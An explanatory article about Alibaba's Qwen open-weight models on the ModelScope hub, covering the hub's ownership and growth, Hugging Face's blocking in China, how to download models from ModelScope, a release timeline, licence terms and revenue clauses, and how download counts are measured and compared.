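# Qwen models on ModelScope: releases, licences, downloads and derivatives

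## What are ModelScope and Qwen, and how have the models been released?

Qwen is a family of AI models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group. The name is short for Tongyi Qianwen, the model Alibaba introduced in April 2023. Most of the family are language models, which write text by predicting one token (a word or word fragment) after another, and many newer ones also take images, audio or video as input. Alibaba offers most of the models as free downloads on Hugging Face, the American site that most of the world's AI developers use, and on ModelScope (魔搭社区), a Chinese site that Alibaba co-founded in November 2022.

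A downloadable model is a set of large files containing the model's parameters, also called weights, which are numerical values set during training. The "7B" in Qwen-7B means that it has seven billion of them. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, distinguishes fully open-source models, whose developers release code, training data and weights, from open-weight models, whose developers release only the weights. Qwen's downloadable models are open-weight. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can run one without using Alibaba's servers, or train it further on new data to produce a fine-tune. Luong calls any model made by modifying another a derivative.

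Developers also publish quantized copies of their models, which store each parameter at lower numerical precision, because users often lack a machine big enough to run the original. By Qwen's own measurements, the 7B model needed about 17 GB of graphics memory at 16-bit precision and 8.2 GB at 4-bit. How much quality is lost depends on the task. The chat model's score fell only from 55.8 to 55.1 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test across 57 subjects, but from 37.2 to 29.9 on HumanEval, a programming test.

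A model hub is a website that stores files like these for people and programs to download. Each model has its own page, with a description, a licence and an identifier made of the owner's name and the model's name, such as `Qwen/Qwen3-8B`. Hugging Face is the largest hub. In *Qwen 3 offers a case study*, the software developer Willison describes ModelScope as effectively the Chinese equivalent of Hugging Face for distributing models.

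### Who runs ModelScope

In *AI 开源生态的全球价值与实践探索*, ModelScope's own report on open-source AI, 戴, 周 and colleagues (2026) write that Alibaba founded the site with the open-source development committee of the China Computer Federation, a professional society. They describe the site as open, neutral and non-profit. Alibaba has tended to leave the federation out. In an August 2023 press release, reprinted by Thailand4, the company credited the launch to Alibaba Cloud, its cloud-computing arm. China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025) also treated ModelScope as Alibaba Cloud's platform.

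These descriptions don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can run a non-profit site and let its competitors use it. One practical test of neutrality is whether competitors actually do. In October 2023 the answer was "not much", at least according to L-Squared, in *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*, an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, who wrote that Chinese companies seemed reluctant to post on a rival's hub and that ModelScope's coverage suffered for it. That has changed. 戴 and colleagues count more than 1,000 contributing organisations, among them Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, all of which compete with Qwen in some way. (A firm can of course have a page on ModelScope and still post some models only elsewhere.)

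Still, ModelScope has close ties to Alibaba. The report lists Tongyi Lab, the Alibaba unit behind Qwen, as a research partner, along with Baidu's model team and others, and it includes a case study that calls Qwen the world's leading open-source model. Besides storing files, ModelScope runs competitions, hosts small applications that people can try in a browser, and has made available more than 100 million hours of free computing time. Alibaba, which sells computing time, is the most likely to be paying for this. It is probably fairer to describe ModelScope as Alibaba's hub, open to everyone else, than as neutral or simply Alibaba's.

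The site has grown quickly:

| Date | Models | Users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | | 1 million | China Daily |
| July–August 2023 | over 1,000 | 2 million | L-Squared; Thailand4 |
| Mid-2025 | over 70,000 | 16 million | China Daily |
| March 2026 | over 170,000 | over 25 million | 戴 and colleagues |

All of these numbers come from Alibaba or ModelScope, and the user totals may well include people who registered once and never came back. Between mid-2025 and March 2026, the number of models more than doubled, while the number of users grew by a bit over half. Some of the new models come from individual developers, whom 戴 and colleagues credit alongside the companies and laboratories.

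Hugging Face hosted more than 365,000 models in October 2023, according to Matsakis (2023) in *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China*. Two and a half years later, ModelScope had fewer than half that number.

### Access to Hugging Face from China

A hub inside China matters because the country's internet filter, the "Great Firewall", blocks Hugging Face. Developers there need a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic around the filter, to open the site. The dates don't support the story this block has encouraged, that China restricted Hugging Face in 2022 and Alibaba built ModelScope to replace it.

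The best evidence on when Hugging Face was blocked in China comes from GFWeb, a research platform that continuously tests millions of websites from inside and outside the country to detect when each one stops loading. Chiu (2024), who had early access to the platform for the news site Rest of World, reported that its data dated the block on huggingface.co to 7 May 2023. GFWeb's tests had been running since February 2022, so they should have detected a block later that year, assuming Hugging Face was on the test list by then.

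Users' complaints fit the May date. L-Squared found a report on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, of an outage on 8 May. Service returned shortly afterwards but failed again by 12 September. Matsakis found complaints on Hugging Face's own forum from May onwards, and in October the company acknowledged the problem and said there was little it could do against government regulations. Hugging Face was also still trying to attract Chinese users in 2023. It started a Chinese-language blog that April, and its China lead spoke at a government-sponsored conference in Shanghai in July. These efforts would have been odd if China had already blocked the site in 2022.

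The authorities' motive is less clear. Both L-Squared and Matsakis suspected the rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, because Hugging Face gives access to models not registered with Chinese regulators. That would explain the September outage, but it explains the May outage less well, because the rules were not yet in force.

ModelScope opened in November 2022, about six months before the first recorded block, so Alibaba can't have founded it in response, but the block did bring it an audience. L-Squared expected researchers at companies and universities to cope, because they tend to have legal access to VPNs, but expected individual programmers and beginners to suffer more.

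戴 and colleagues dispute the idea that developers use Chinese hubs as a second-best substitute forced on them by network limits. They cite a survey with about 10,000 responses, in which the most popular reasons for choosing a Chinese open-source community were the applications on offer and friendliness to newcomers (54% each). But respondents could choose several reasons, and about 44% chose the network environment. ModelScope ran the survey, so people who had given up on the site were unlikely to be in it. The survey is good evidence that users like ModelScope for reasons other than network limits, but it gives little reason to think the firewall doesn't matter.

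China probably still blocks Hugging Face. In June 2026, Voidly (2026), a lesser-known project that monitors internet censorship, listed it among the AI services that the country's firewall blocks. By 30 November, the project had paused the live check behind its page *Is Hugging Face blocked in China?* and was giving no verdict, so the latest reading is about half a year old.

### How a download works

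A lot of AI software downloads models from Hugging Face by default, which is a problem for users in China. People usually run Qwen models in Python with Transformers, a library that Hugging Face maintains. The program passes the library an identifier like `Qwen/Qwen3-8B`, and the library fetches the model's files from Hugging Face and loads them into memory. If the connection fails, the program stops.

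To get the model from ModelScope instead, the user changes only the download step. The user finds the model's page on ModelScope, where Qwen has an organisation page much like its one on Hugging Face, and copies the identifier. After installing ModelScope's own software library, the user can download the files with the command-line tool `modelscope download`.

The same library also works from inside a Python program. In Qwen's example from 2023, the function `snapshot_download('qwen/Qwen-14B-Chat')` copies the model into a folder on the user's machine and returns the folder's location. The program then gives Transformers that location in place of the identifier, and Transformers loads the model from disk. A shorter route is to import the loading functions from `modelscope` where the program would otherwise import them from `transformers`. The functions have the same names, so the rest of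 the code barely changes. (One small trap: in the 2023 examples for ModelScope the owner's name is usually `qwen`, with a small q, and on Hugging Face it is `Qwen`.)

People who run models for many users at once normally use a serving program such as vLLM or SGLang, which loads the model and answers requests over a network. These programs download models themselves. If the user sets `VLLM_USE_MODELSCOPE=true` or `SGLANG_USE_MODELSCOPE=true` before starting the program, an ordinary command such as `vllm serve Qwen/Qwen3-8B` looks for the model on ModelScope.

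Qwen's instructions for Qwen3 "strongly advise" users, especially those in mainland China, to use ModelScope. In 2023 the team had also suggested it to people who had network trouble with Hugging Face. Under the Qwen3 instructions, however, users still have to turn ModelScope on themselves. The sample command for llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, downloads the files from Hugging Face, and Ollama, another popular program of this kind, has its own model library.

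### The releases

Alibaba published its first open-weight models, Qwen-7B and the conversational version Qwen-7B-Chat, on 3 August 2023. TechNode reported at the time that no other Chinese tech giant had opened up a model of this kind.

A Qwen "release" usually includes several models. By the end of 2023, the first generation came in four sizes, each offered as a base model, a chat model and two quantized chat models. Qwen's project page linked all sixteen models on both hubs. Three years of releasing models this way helps explain the large total. The Qwen team's own count had passed 460 by August 2026, according to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*.

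A label such as 30B-A3B in a model's name indicates a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. A 30B-A3B model has 30 billion parameters in total and activates about 3 billion at a time. It takes up as much storage as any other 30B model but needs far less computation to run. Qwen's first open-weight model of this type was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B. Four-digit endings are dates, so Qwen3-2507 is the July 2025 update of Qwen3.

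In the table, "both" means ModelScope and Hugging Face. A blank cell means unconfirmed, not absent.

| Release | Date | Sizes | Hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 3 August 2023 | 7B | both |
| Qwen-14B | 25 September 2023 | 14B | both |
| Qwen-72B and Qwen-1.8B | 30 November 2023 | 72B, 1.8B | both |
| Qwen1.5 | 5 February 2024 | several; MoE-A2.7B followed on 28 March | |
| Qwen2 | 6 June 2024 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 57B-A14B, 72B | |
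| Qwen2.5 | 19 September 2024 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | 32B | |
| QwQ-32B | March 2025 | 32B | |
| Qwen3 | 29 April 2025 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B, 30B-A3B, 235B-A22B | both |
| Qwen3-2507 | 21 July to 6 August 2025 | 4B, 30B-A3B, 235B-A22B | both |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | | |
| Qwen3.6 | April 2026 | | |
| Qwen3.8 | August 2026 | 2.4T-A95B, 27B, Flash-Next | |
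| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 4 December 2026 | 35B-A3B | both |

The exact days up to August 2025 come from the news logs on Qwen's project pages. Where only later lists supply a date, the table gives just the month, because those lists often confuse the day Alibaba released a model with the day somebody wrote about it. For example, some histories date Qwen-72B to December 2023, when newspapers covered it, but Qwen's log gives 30 November. Qwen3 is dated both 28 and 29 April 2025 because of time zones. Geopolitechs' *Qwen3* recorded that Alibaba unveiled it in the early hours of 29 April in China, when it was still 28 April in Europe and America.

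QwQ is a line of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Qwen3 added that ability to the main family, with a switch between a "thinking" mode and a faster one that answers directly. The July 2025 update split the two modes into separate models again, which the team released one by one over about two weeks.

The newest model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, takes text, images and video, and can handle more than a million tokens at once, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). 第一财经's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) reported that the weights were on ModelScope and Hugging Face the same day.

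There is no good evidence that either hub gets the models first. Qwen announced each 2023 release in the table for both hubs at the same time. Alibaba did the same with Qwen3, adding GitHub, the code-sharing site where the team keeps its instructions. The timing of Qwen-7B can be checked slightly more closely, because the upload history of Qwen (2023) on Hugging Face has entries from 3 August, the day of the announcement. A head start of a few hours would not show up in these records.

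Alibaba kept posting Qwen models to both ModelScope and Hugging Face after the firewall cut off access to Hugging Face for most people in China. It released Qwen-14B on both hubs on 25 September 2023, about two weeks after the block began.

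## What do the licences allow, and which models are withheld?

The terms for using a Qwen model depend on the model, not on the hub it came from. Alibaba Cloud grants the licence, and Qwen directs users of its recent models to the licence file posted with the weights on either hub. Under Alibaba's 2023 and 2024 licences, anyone who uses or distributes a model accepts the terms by doing so, even without clicking anything. Any terms ModelScope sets for using its site apply in addition to the model's licence.

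Most open Qwen models now use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with few conditions. Alibaba has written stricter licences for some models, usually the largest.

| Models | Licence | Who needs Alibaba's permission for commercial use? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, 14B and 72B | Tongyi Qianwen | products with over 100 million monthly users |
| Qwen-1.8B | Tongyi Qianwen Research | everyone |
| Qwen2-72B | Tongyi Qianwen | products with over 100 million monthly users |
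| Other Qwen2 models | Apache 2.0 | nobody |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen | products with over 100 million monthly users |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen Research | everyone |
| Other Qwen2.5 models | Apache 2.0 | nobody |
| Open Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models | Apache 2.0 | nobody |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | nobody |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Qwen3.8-Max | model hosts and sellers of AI work assistants, above US$50 million a year |

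### Alibaba's licences of 2023 and 2024

Alibaba's first Qwen licence and Qwen-7B are both dated 3 August 2023. Under Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement* (2023), anyone in the world may use, copy, modify and redistribute the model for free. Anyone who redistributes it must include the agreement, mark the files they changed and keep a one-line copyright notice. They own their modifications.

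Commercial use is free for companies whose product or service has no more than 100 million monthly active users. Above that threshold, a company must request a licence from Alibaba and has no right to use the model until Alibaba agrees. The threshold covers all users of the product, not just those who use its Qwen feature. On a plain reading, a messaging app with 200 million users would need permission to add a Qwen-based translation button, even if few people used it.

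Few companies are that big, so the clause on training mattered more to most developers. It forbade them to use the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model, except Qwen itself and models derived from it. A laboratory could fine-tune Qwen-7B on its own data, but it couldn't train a rival model on worked answers generated by Qwen-7B. Training on another model's outputs is common because generating examples this way costs far less than having people write them.

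Alibaba released some models, including Qwen-1.8B, the smallest of the first generation, under Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen Research License Agreement*. The main difference in this licence is that any commercial use requires permission. Its conditions on passing on copies are the same.

In September 2024 Alibaba dropped the ban on training other models and asked for credit instead. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* (2024), which came with Qwen2.5-72B, lets people train any model they like on Qwen's outputs. If they then distribute the new model or make it available, they must prominently display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in its documentation. A company that keeps the new model to itself owes no credit. (The credit rule is wider than the old ban in one way, since it covers any AI model and the ban covered only language models.)

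Much else stayed the same, including the threshold of 100 million users. Both agreements put disputes under Chinese law and give the courts of Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, exclusive jurisdiction. Alibaba can end the licence if a user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model. The licence also ends if the user sues anyone claiming that the model or its outputs infringe the user's intellectual property. For example, a newspaper that sued Alibaba for training on its articles would lose the right to run Qwen2.5-72B.

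ScanCode's LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, lists both agreements as "Proprietary Free". They let most people use the models without charge, but they aren't open-source licences.

### The move to Apache 2.0, and back

Apache 2.0 has no user or revenue threshold, sets no rules for outputs and doesn't specify a court for disputes. People who redistribute the model must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. The licence is irrevocable, so Alibaba can't withdraw the permission it gave for an earlier model, though it can publish its next one on different terms. A user who brings a patent suit over the model loses only the patent rights that came with the licence.

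Alibaba released every Qwen2 model except the 72B under Apache 2.0. Qwen2-72B kept the 2023 agreement, including its ban on training other models. In Qwen2.5, the exceptions were the 72B and the 3B. Qwen (2024) released the 3B under a research licence, while the 1.5B and 7B models were free for commercial use. A company has an obvious reason to want some control over its largest model, but size alone can't explain the restriction on the 3B.

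Alibaba released all the open Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, including the 235-billion-parameter one. It had applied special terms to its earlier 72B models.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, describe a wider shift towards permissive licences at about this time. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0, and many other Chinese developers adopted one of the two in 2025. Qwen3's release in April 2025 fits that account. But Alibaba had used Apache 2.0 for most Qwen models since June 2024, so DeepSeek's example can explain at most why the largest model also received that licence.

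In August 2026, Alibaba again made an exception for its largest model. It released Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0 but the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B under a new licence of its own. Other Chinese companies were also tightening their terms. Brand and Lambert report that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 requires commercial agreements from companies that run or fine-tune the model for others, and that MiniMax M3 requires them above a revenue threshold. Google and Meta had meanwhile loosened their terms by moving to Apache 2.0.

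### What the US$50 million clause demands

The article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* likens the Qwen3.8-Max licence to the MIT licence with extra conditions for large businesses. Those with more than 100 million monthly active users or US$20 million in monthly revenue must give attribution. Another condition applies at US$50 million a year, but accounts of it differ.

The phrase "revenue sharing" predates the release of the weights. On 7 August, five days before Alibaba posted them, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reported that Alibaba planned to take a share of what large commercial users earned from the model. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026), the licence requires certain businesses to obtain a separate licence once their aggregate revenue passes US$50 million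 in any consecutive 12 months. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) gives the same threshold and says companies above it must negotiate a commercial licence.

A company that crosses the threshold has to reach an agreement with Alibaba or stop using the model for that business, so "commercial licence" is the accurate description. Alibaba may well ask for a share of revenue in those negotiations, but a company doesn't owe one just because it crossed the threshold.

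One of the two kinds of business the clause covers is "Model as a Service", which means letting outsiders run or fine-tune the model with "meaningful control" over the inputs, parameters or training data. They might do this through an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another). Under the licence's definition, the customer has this control, although Forkast describes the provider as having it. An ordinary paid API clearly qualifies. A hotel's booking chatbot is a less clear case, because guests can type what they like but the hotel decides most of what the model is for.

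The clause also covers any "AI Work Assistant", a standalone product designed mainly for AI-assisted coding or office work. The licence's examples are Qoder and QwenWork, both Alibaba products, which suggests that the clause is aimed at their competitors. Single-purpose tools such as translators don't count.

Most large companies are in neither business, so a bank with billions in revenue, for example, can use the model to summarise its own documents without a separate licence. A company that sells AI services is also exempt for internal use, as long as no third party gets access to the model, its outputs or its underlying capabilities.

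It is less certain which revenue counts. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* applies the US$50 million to services built on the model, whereas eWeek and Forkast apply it to the business's aggregate revenue. *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a page from Vercel, which sells access to the model, also refers to what the provider earns without limiting this to Qwen. The word "aggregate" supports the broader reading. The clause would apply to a big cloud company that earns very little from Qwen only under that reading.

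### A worked example

Suppose a hosting company earned US$80 million over the past 12 months, including US$3 million from Qwen. It runs both Qwen3.8 models on its own machines and sells access to them through an API.

The company needs no permission to use the 27B model. The model's Apache 2.0 licence has no revenue threshold.

The company needs a separate licence from Alibaba for the 2.4T model because it is selling a model as a service and its total revenue is above the threshold. (If only revenue from the model counted, its US$3 million would be well below the threshold.) The attribution rule probably doesn't apply, because revenue of US$80 million a year averages about US$6.7 million a month, a third of the level that triggers the rule, and few hosting companies have 100 million users.

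The company could drop the 2.4T model and keep selling the 27B. Or it could stop hosting the 2.4T model and pass customers' requests to another company that hosts it, because the licence doesn't count only relaying requests as Model as a Service. The other company would need the licence if it was over the threshold.

A smaller company would have to watch the 12-month window, which need not match its financial year. Suppose it earned US$20 million from January to June, US$25 million from July to December and US$30 million from January to June of the next year. It earned only US$45 million in the first calendar year, but it earned US$55 million in the 12 months from July to June, which is enough to meet the threshold.

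The clause also affects people who don't run hosting companies. The full weights take up about 4.89 TB, according to Vercel, so most people can use the model only through a host. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* expected much of the benefit of the open weights to come from hosts competing on price. That competition will be weaker if every large host first has to make a deal with Alibaba, which sells access to its own version. Smaller hosts don't need a deal and can still offer lower prices if they can afford the hardware.

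Alibaba's revenue threshold is much lower than at least one rival's. Zhipu's licence for GLM-5.3, as Brand and Lambert quote it, applies only to model-hosting businesses whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeds US$10 billion over 12 months. That is 200 times Alibaba's threshold, though Zhipu requires those companies to pass a security review.

### The models Alibaba keeps closed

Alibaba has never released the weights of several of its strongest models, so customers can use them only through its own services or API. Alibaba calls the top model in each generation "Max". According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the company started the Max line in January 2025 and kept every Max model closed until Qwen3.8. Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max are among the withheld models.

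*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* puts the start of the closed period later, in late 2025. The two dates are compatible if "top-tier" covers more than the models labelled Max, because Alibaba still released Qwen3's 235B model openly in April 2025, and that model was a flagship by ordinary standards.

The open releases include no Qwen3.7 model. In Qwen's log, the next entry after Qwen3.6-27B in April 2026 is the 2.4T model on 12 August.

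Even the 2.4T release was partial. Qwen describes the hosted Qwen3.8-Max as the official version, with more features than the downloadable weights. The downloadable model takes only text and always reasons before answering, while the hosted one also accepts images and can answer without reasoning first. The downloadable model handles 262,144 tokens at a time by default, and users can extend this to about a million, which is the hosted model's default.

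Alibaba launched its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, in November 2026 without releasing the weights. It may still release them later, because Qwen3.8-Max was also available only as a service for its first ten days.

In its release notes for Qwen3.8, Alibaba stresses that a Max-class model is open for the first time, but doesn't explain why it withheld the earlier ones. The obvious explanation is commercial, since Alibaba charges for access to the Max models (US$2 per million input tokens for Qwen3.8-Max) and other hosts can't compete to serve a model they can't download. eWeek sees the free 27B model as part of the same plan, because developers who build on it may become paying customers if they later need a stronger model.

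Competition may explain the change in August. While Alibaba kept its best models closed, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) took turns leading among open-weight models. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max within days of Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.

### Possible limits from Beijing

The Chinese government could also restrict what Alibaba publishes abroad. In August 2026 Forkast wrote that China's Ministry of Commerce had signalled possible export rules on AI and semiconductor technology, to counter foreign controls. Forkast cited no document or official and didn't explain whether such rules would cover downloadable weights, so its report is weak evidence that a ban is coming. It also found no explicit geographic restrictions in the Qwen3.8-Max licence, despite speculation that there would be some.

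Alibaba was still publishing abroad in early December, when it put Qwen4-35B-A3B on Hugging Face. But that model is far smaller than the flagships, so a rule aimed at leading models might not apply to it.

Alibaba's older licences, from 2023 and 2024, state that Chinese, American or other export controls may apply to the models, and require users to comply with them. Apache 2.0 has no such clause, although users still have to obey the law where they live. New Chinese rules could stop Alibaba from uploading its next model to Hugging Face, but would have little effect on copies of earlier models that people outside China already have.

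## How often is Qwen downloaded, and how much of that is from ModelScope?

Hugging Face counted about two billion downloads of Qwen models in the first seven months of 2026, far more than for Google's or Meta's models. ModelScope's number is much harder to establish. Alibaba's claims imply that between almost none and about 40% of Qwen downloads happen outside Hugging Face, depending on which news report of those claims is right. ModelScope would account for only part of that share.

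### What counts as a download

Hubs count requests for files rather than the people who make them. Hugging Face counts requests for one of a model's files, normally a small settings file called `config.json`. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every GET or HEAD request for that file counts as a download. A GET request fetches the file, while a HEAD request fetches only details about it, such as its size. Programs often send a HEAD request to check that their copy is current, so a program can add to the download count without transferring any of the model.

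Hugging Face counts downloads differently for GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses, which packs a whole model into one file. It counts every GGUF file, so someone who downloads a whole repository with ten quantized versions of a model adds ten downloads.

Hugging Face counts repeat downloads by the same user separately in these figures. It also sells publishers a count of unique downloaders, so Alibaba may know how many Qwen has.

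A software project whose automated tests load Qwen3-0.6B from Hugging Face 50 times a day would add about 18,000 downloads in a year, while a bank that downloads Qwen3-32B once and copies it to a thousand of its own servers would add only one.

Lambert and Brand (2026) warn in *The ATOM Report*, a study of how widely people use open models, that download totals can be too high or too low. Test systems, bots and repeated requests inflate the totals, especially for small models. The totals also undercount companies and cloud services that keep private copies, and Hugging Face's counters miss downloads from ModelScope and other hubs.

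Even Hugging Face's all-time download totals sometimes fall. In June 2026, a user who records them daily reported that the total for Qwen3.5-4B had dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days (forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*). Hugging Face replied that it knew about the issue and was working on it.

ModelScope doesn't seem to have published an equivalent rule, but its download code gives a good hint. Alibaba's *Source code for swift.hub.snapshot_download*, part of a toolkit for fine-tuning models, first requests a list of the model's files from ModelScope, marking that request `Snapshot: True`. It then fetches the files one by one without the marker. ModelScope's own library makes the same kind of request.

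The marker probably causes ModelScope to count one download. The toolkit leaves it out when a setting called `CI_TEST` is present, and the only likely reason is to keep test runs out of a count.

If that guess is right, the two hubs count downloads in broadly similar ways. Both would count a model once, however many files it has, and both would count repeat requests, because the toolkit requests the list before it checks which files are already on disk. The `CI_TEST` exemption would exclude Alibaba's own tests, but not those of outside developers who don't know about the setting. ModelScope might not count people who fetch a single file, though it may have some other way of counting them.

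### The counts on Hugging Face

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. Hugging Face gave them monthly download data for the leading developers, covering November 2023 to early July 2025. Since then, their own program has recorded every public model's download total each day. They removed unusual spikes from the older data but not from the newer data.

By this count, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama family in September 2025, when each had about 325 million downloads. By March 2026, Qwen had reached 942.1 million and Llama 476.0 million. In February 2026 alone, Qwen had 153.6 million downloads, more than double the combined 71.2 million of eight other leading developers. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, which may have exaggerated the lead, but Qwen also had more downloads than eight rivals combined in December, with 87.5 million to their 61.3 million.

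Hugging Face has since published larger numbers in *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026). According to eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026), Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads from January to July, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* gives a total of 2.061 billion when every Qwen repository is included.

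That is about 292 million a month, nearly twice what Lambert and Brand found for February. Growth over the year may explain some of the difference. Their study also leaves out embedding models, including Qwen's, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search it by meaning.

Software can download an embedding model very frequently. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* reports about 1.55 billion downloads over the same seven months for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a single embedding model that is several years old and unrelated to Alibaba. That is three-quarters of the Qwen family's total.

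The way spikes in downloads are treated could also affect the count a lot. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found that Qwen2.5 models of up to 7B had more than 750 million downloads in 2025. Lambert and Brand's figures imply only about 700 million for all the Qwen models they tracked, from November 2023 to the end of 2025. (This is their March total minus February's downloads and an assumed 87.5 million for January, the same as December.) The 942.1 million is therefore better read as a conservative count for Qwen's language models than as all the downloads Hugging Face recorded.

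### Why small models dominate

Models under 10B account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. These are some of the all-time totals they recorded on Hugging Face on 23 May 2026 ("Instruct" models are trained to follow instructions, and "VL" models also take images):

| Model | Downloads |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 206.8 million |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 175 million |
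| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 133.8 million |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 108 million |
| Qwen3-8B | 63 million |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.1 million |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 4.4 million |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 3.8 million |

Small models are downloaded more than large ones mainly because they cost less to run. A model with one or two billion parameters runs on a laptop, while one with several hundred billion needs a rack of expensive processors, which far fewer people can afford. Lambert and Brand say that a 1.5B model routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as a 400B one.

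Automated testing adds to the gap. To check that their software works with Qwen3, developers can use a small model with the same architecture as the 235B model and find most of the same bugs in seconds. Their tests may download the small model every time someone changes the code.

Qwen's lead therefore comes partly from the sizes of the models it publishes. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models between 0.6B and 8B had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models Lambert and Brand tracked from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Several of those companies publish mostly very large models. Among models above 250B, where Qwen doesn't have this advantage, DeepSeek leads with 47% of downloads.

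Rankings by use can look very different from rankings by downloads. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hosted models, reports how much text its most popular open models process. In January 2026, DeepSeek's models processed 31.1% of that text and those of the phone maker Xiaomi 27.2%, although Xiaomi had no comparable presence in the download counts. OpenRouter's figures are also biased, because people who run a small model on their own machine have no reason to use the service.

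### Alibaba's claims

Alibaba announced two different totals for Qwen downloads on Hugging Face in January 2026. On 13 January, Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026) attributed the 700 million figure to the Qwen team. Alibaba Cloud later said that Qwen had passed one billion downloads there by 21 January.

Qwen can't have gained 300 million downloads in about a week, because even at the average rate for 2026, eight days would add fewer than 80 million. The 700 million figure probably comes from Lambert and Brand's data or very similar data. It matches the total implied by their figures for the start of the year, and Xinhua compares Qwen's December downloads with those of the same eight rivals. The one billion figure presumably covers more kinds of model and includes the spikes.

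In August, Alibaba said in an emailed statement that Qwen had passed three billion downloads. News organisations disagree about the period:

- Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, a Bloomberg story, wrote that Qwen had gained them in the past six months. 钟 (2026), in *阿里Qwen开源模型半年下载量突破30亿次，登顶全球首位*, said the same, possibly following Bloomberg.
- CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily article reprinted by a Chinese trade body, called the figure a cumulative total across all platforms. So did eWeek.

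Zhang mistakenly attributed the figure of three billion downloads to Hugging Face's report. Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion. TNW compared the two figures and concluded that Alibaba's was about a third larger, but it is nearly 50% larger. The comparison is fair only if both figures cover the same period and the same hubs, and Alibaba's apparently covers more hubs.

### Estimating ModelScope's share

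If the three billion covers only six months, a lot of downloads must have happened outside Hugging Face. Hugging Face's figure is 2.045 billion over seven months. Subtracting all of it leaves 955 million, or 32% of the total. Subtracting six months at the same average rate, about 1.75 billion, leaves 1.25 billion, or 42%.

If the three billion is an all-time total, Hugging Face accounts for nearly all of it. Adding the one-billion total from January to the 2.045 billion for 2026 gives 3.045 billion, slightly more than Alibaba's figure for all platforms combined. This sum counts the first three weeks of January twice, an overlap of roughly 200 million downloads at the year's average rate of about 9.6 million a day.

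| | Three billion in six months | Three billion all-time |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | about 1.75 billion | about 2.84 billion by the end of July |
| Everywhere else | about 1.25 billion | about 160 million |
| Share outside Hugging Face | 42% | 5% |

Both estimates of the share outside Hugging Face are probably a bit high. If downloads grew during the year, January had fewer than an average month, so the overlap was smaller and Hugging Face's all-time total was larger. Growth would also put more than six-sevenths of the 2026 downloads in the last six months. Alibaba also made its claim in mid-August. By then, two more weeks at the average rate would have added about 135 million downloads on Hugging Face, which would almost close the gap in the all-time estimate.

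Using Xinhua's figure of 700 million instead would leave around 300 million downloads elsewhere, or 10%. But if the 700 million covers only language models, this calculation mixes two ways of counting.

The all-time reading seems more likely, because both of Alibaba's January figures were cumulative and "passed three billion" is a natural next milestone. But this reading leaves very few downloads for ModelScope, which has hosted Qwen since 2023 and claims more than 25 million users. Rounding could explain this, since "more than three billion" is a minimum. A true total of 3.3 billion would leave several hundred million downloads for other hubs.

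Even on the six-month reading, Hugging Face accounts for more than half of all downloads. ModelScope could be ahead only if Alibaba greatly understated its total, which would be odd in a promotional claim, or if ModelScope's count left out many downloads that Hugging Face would include.

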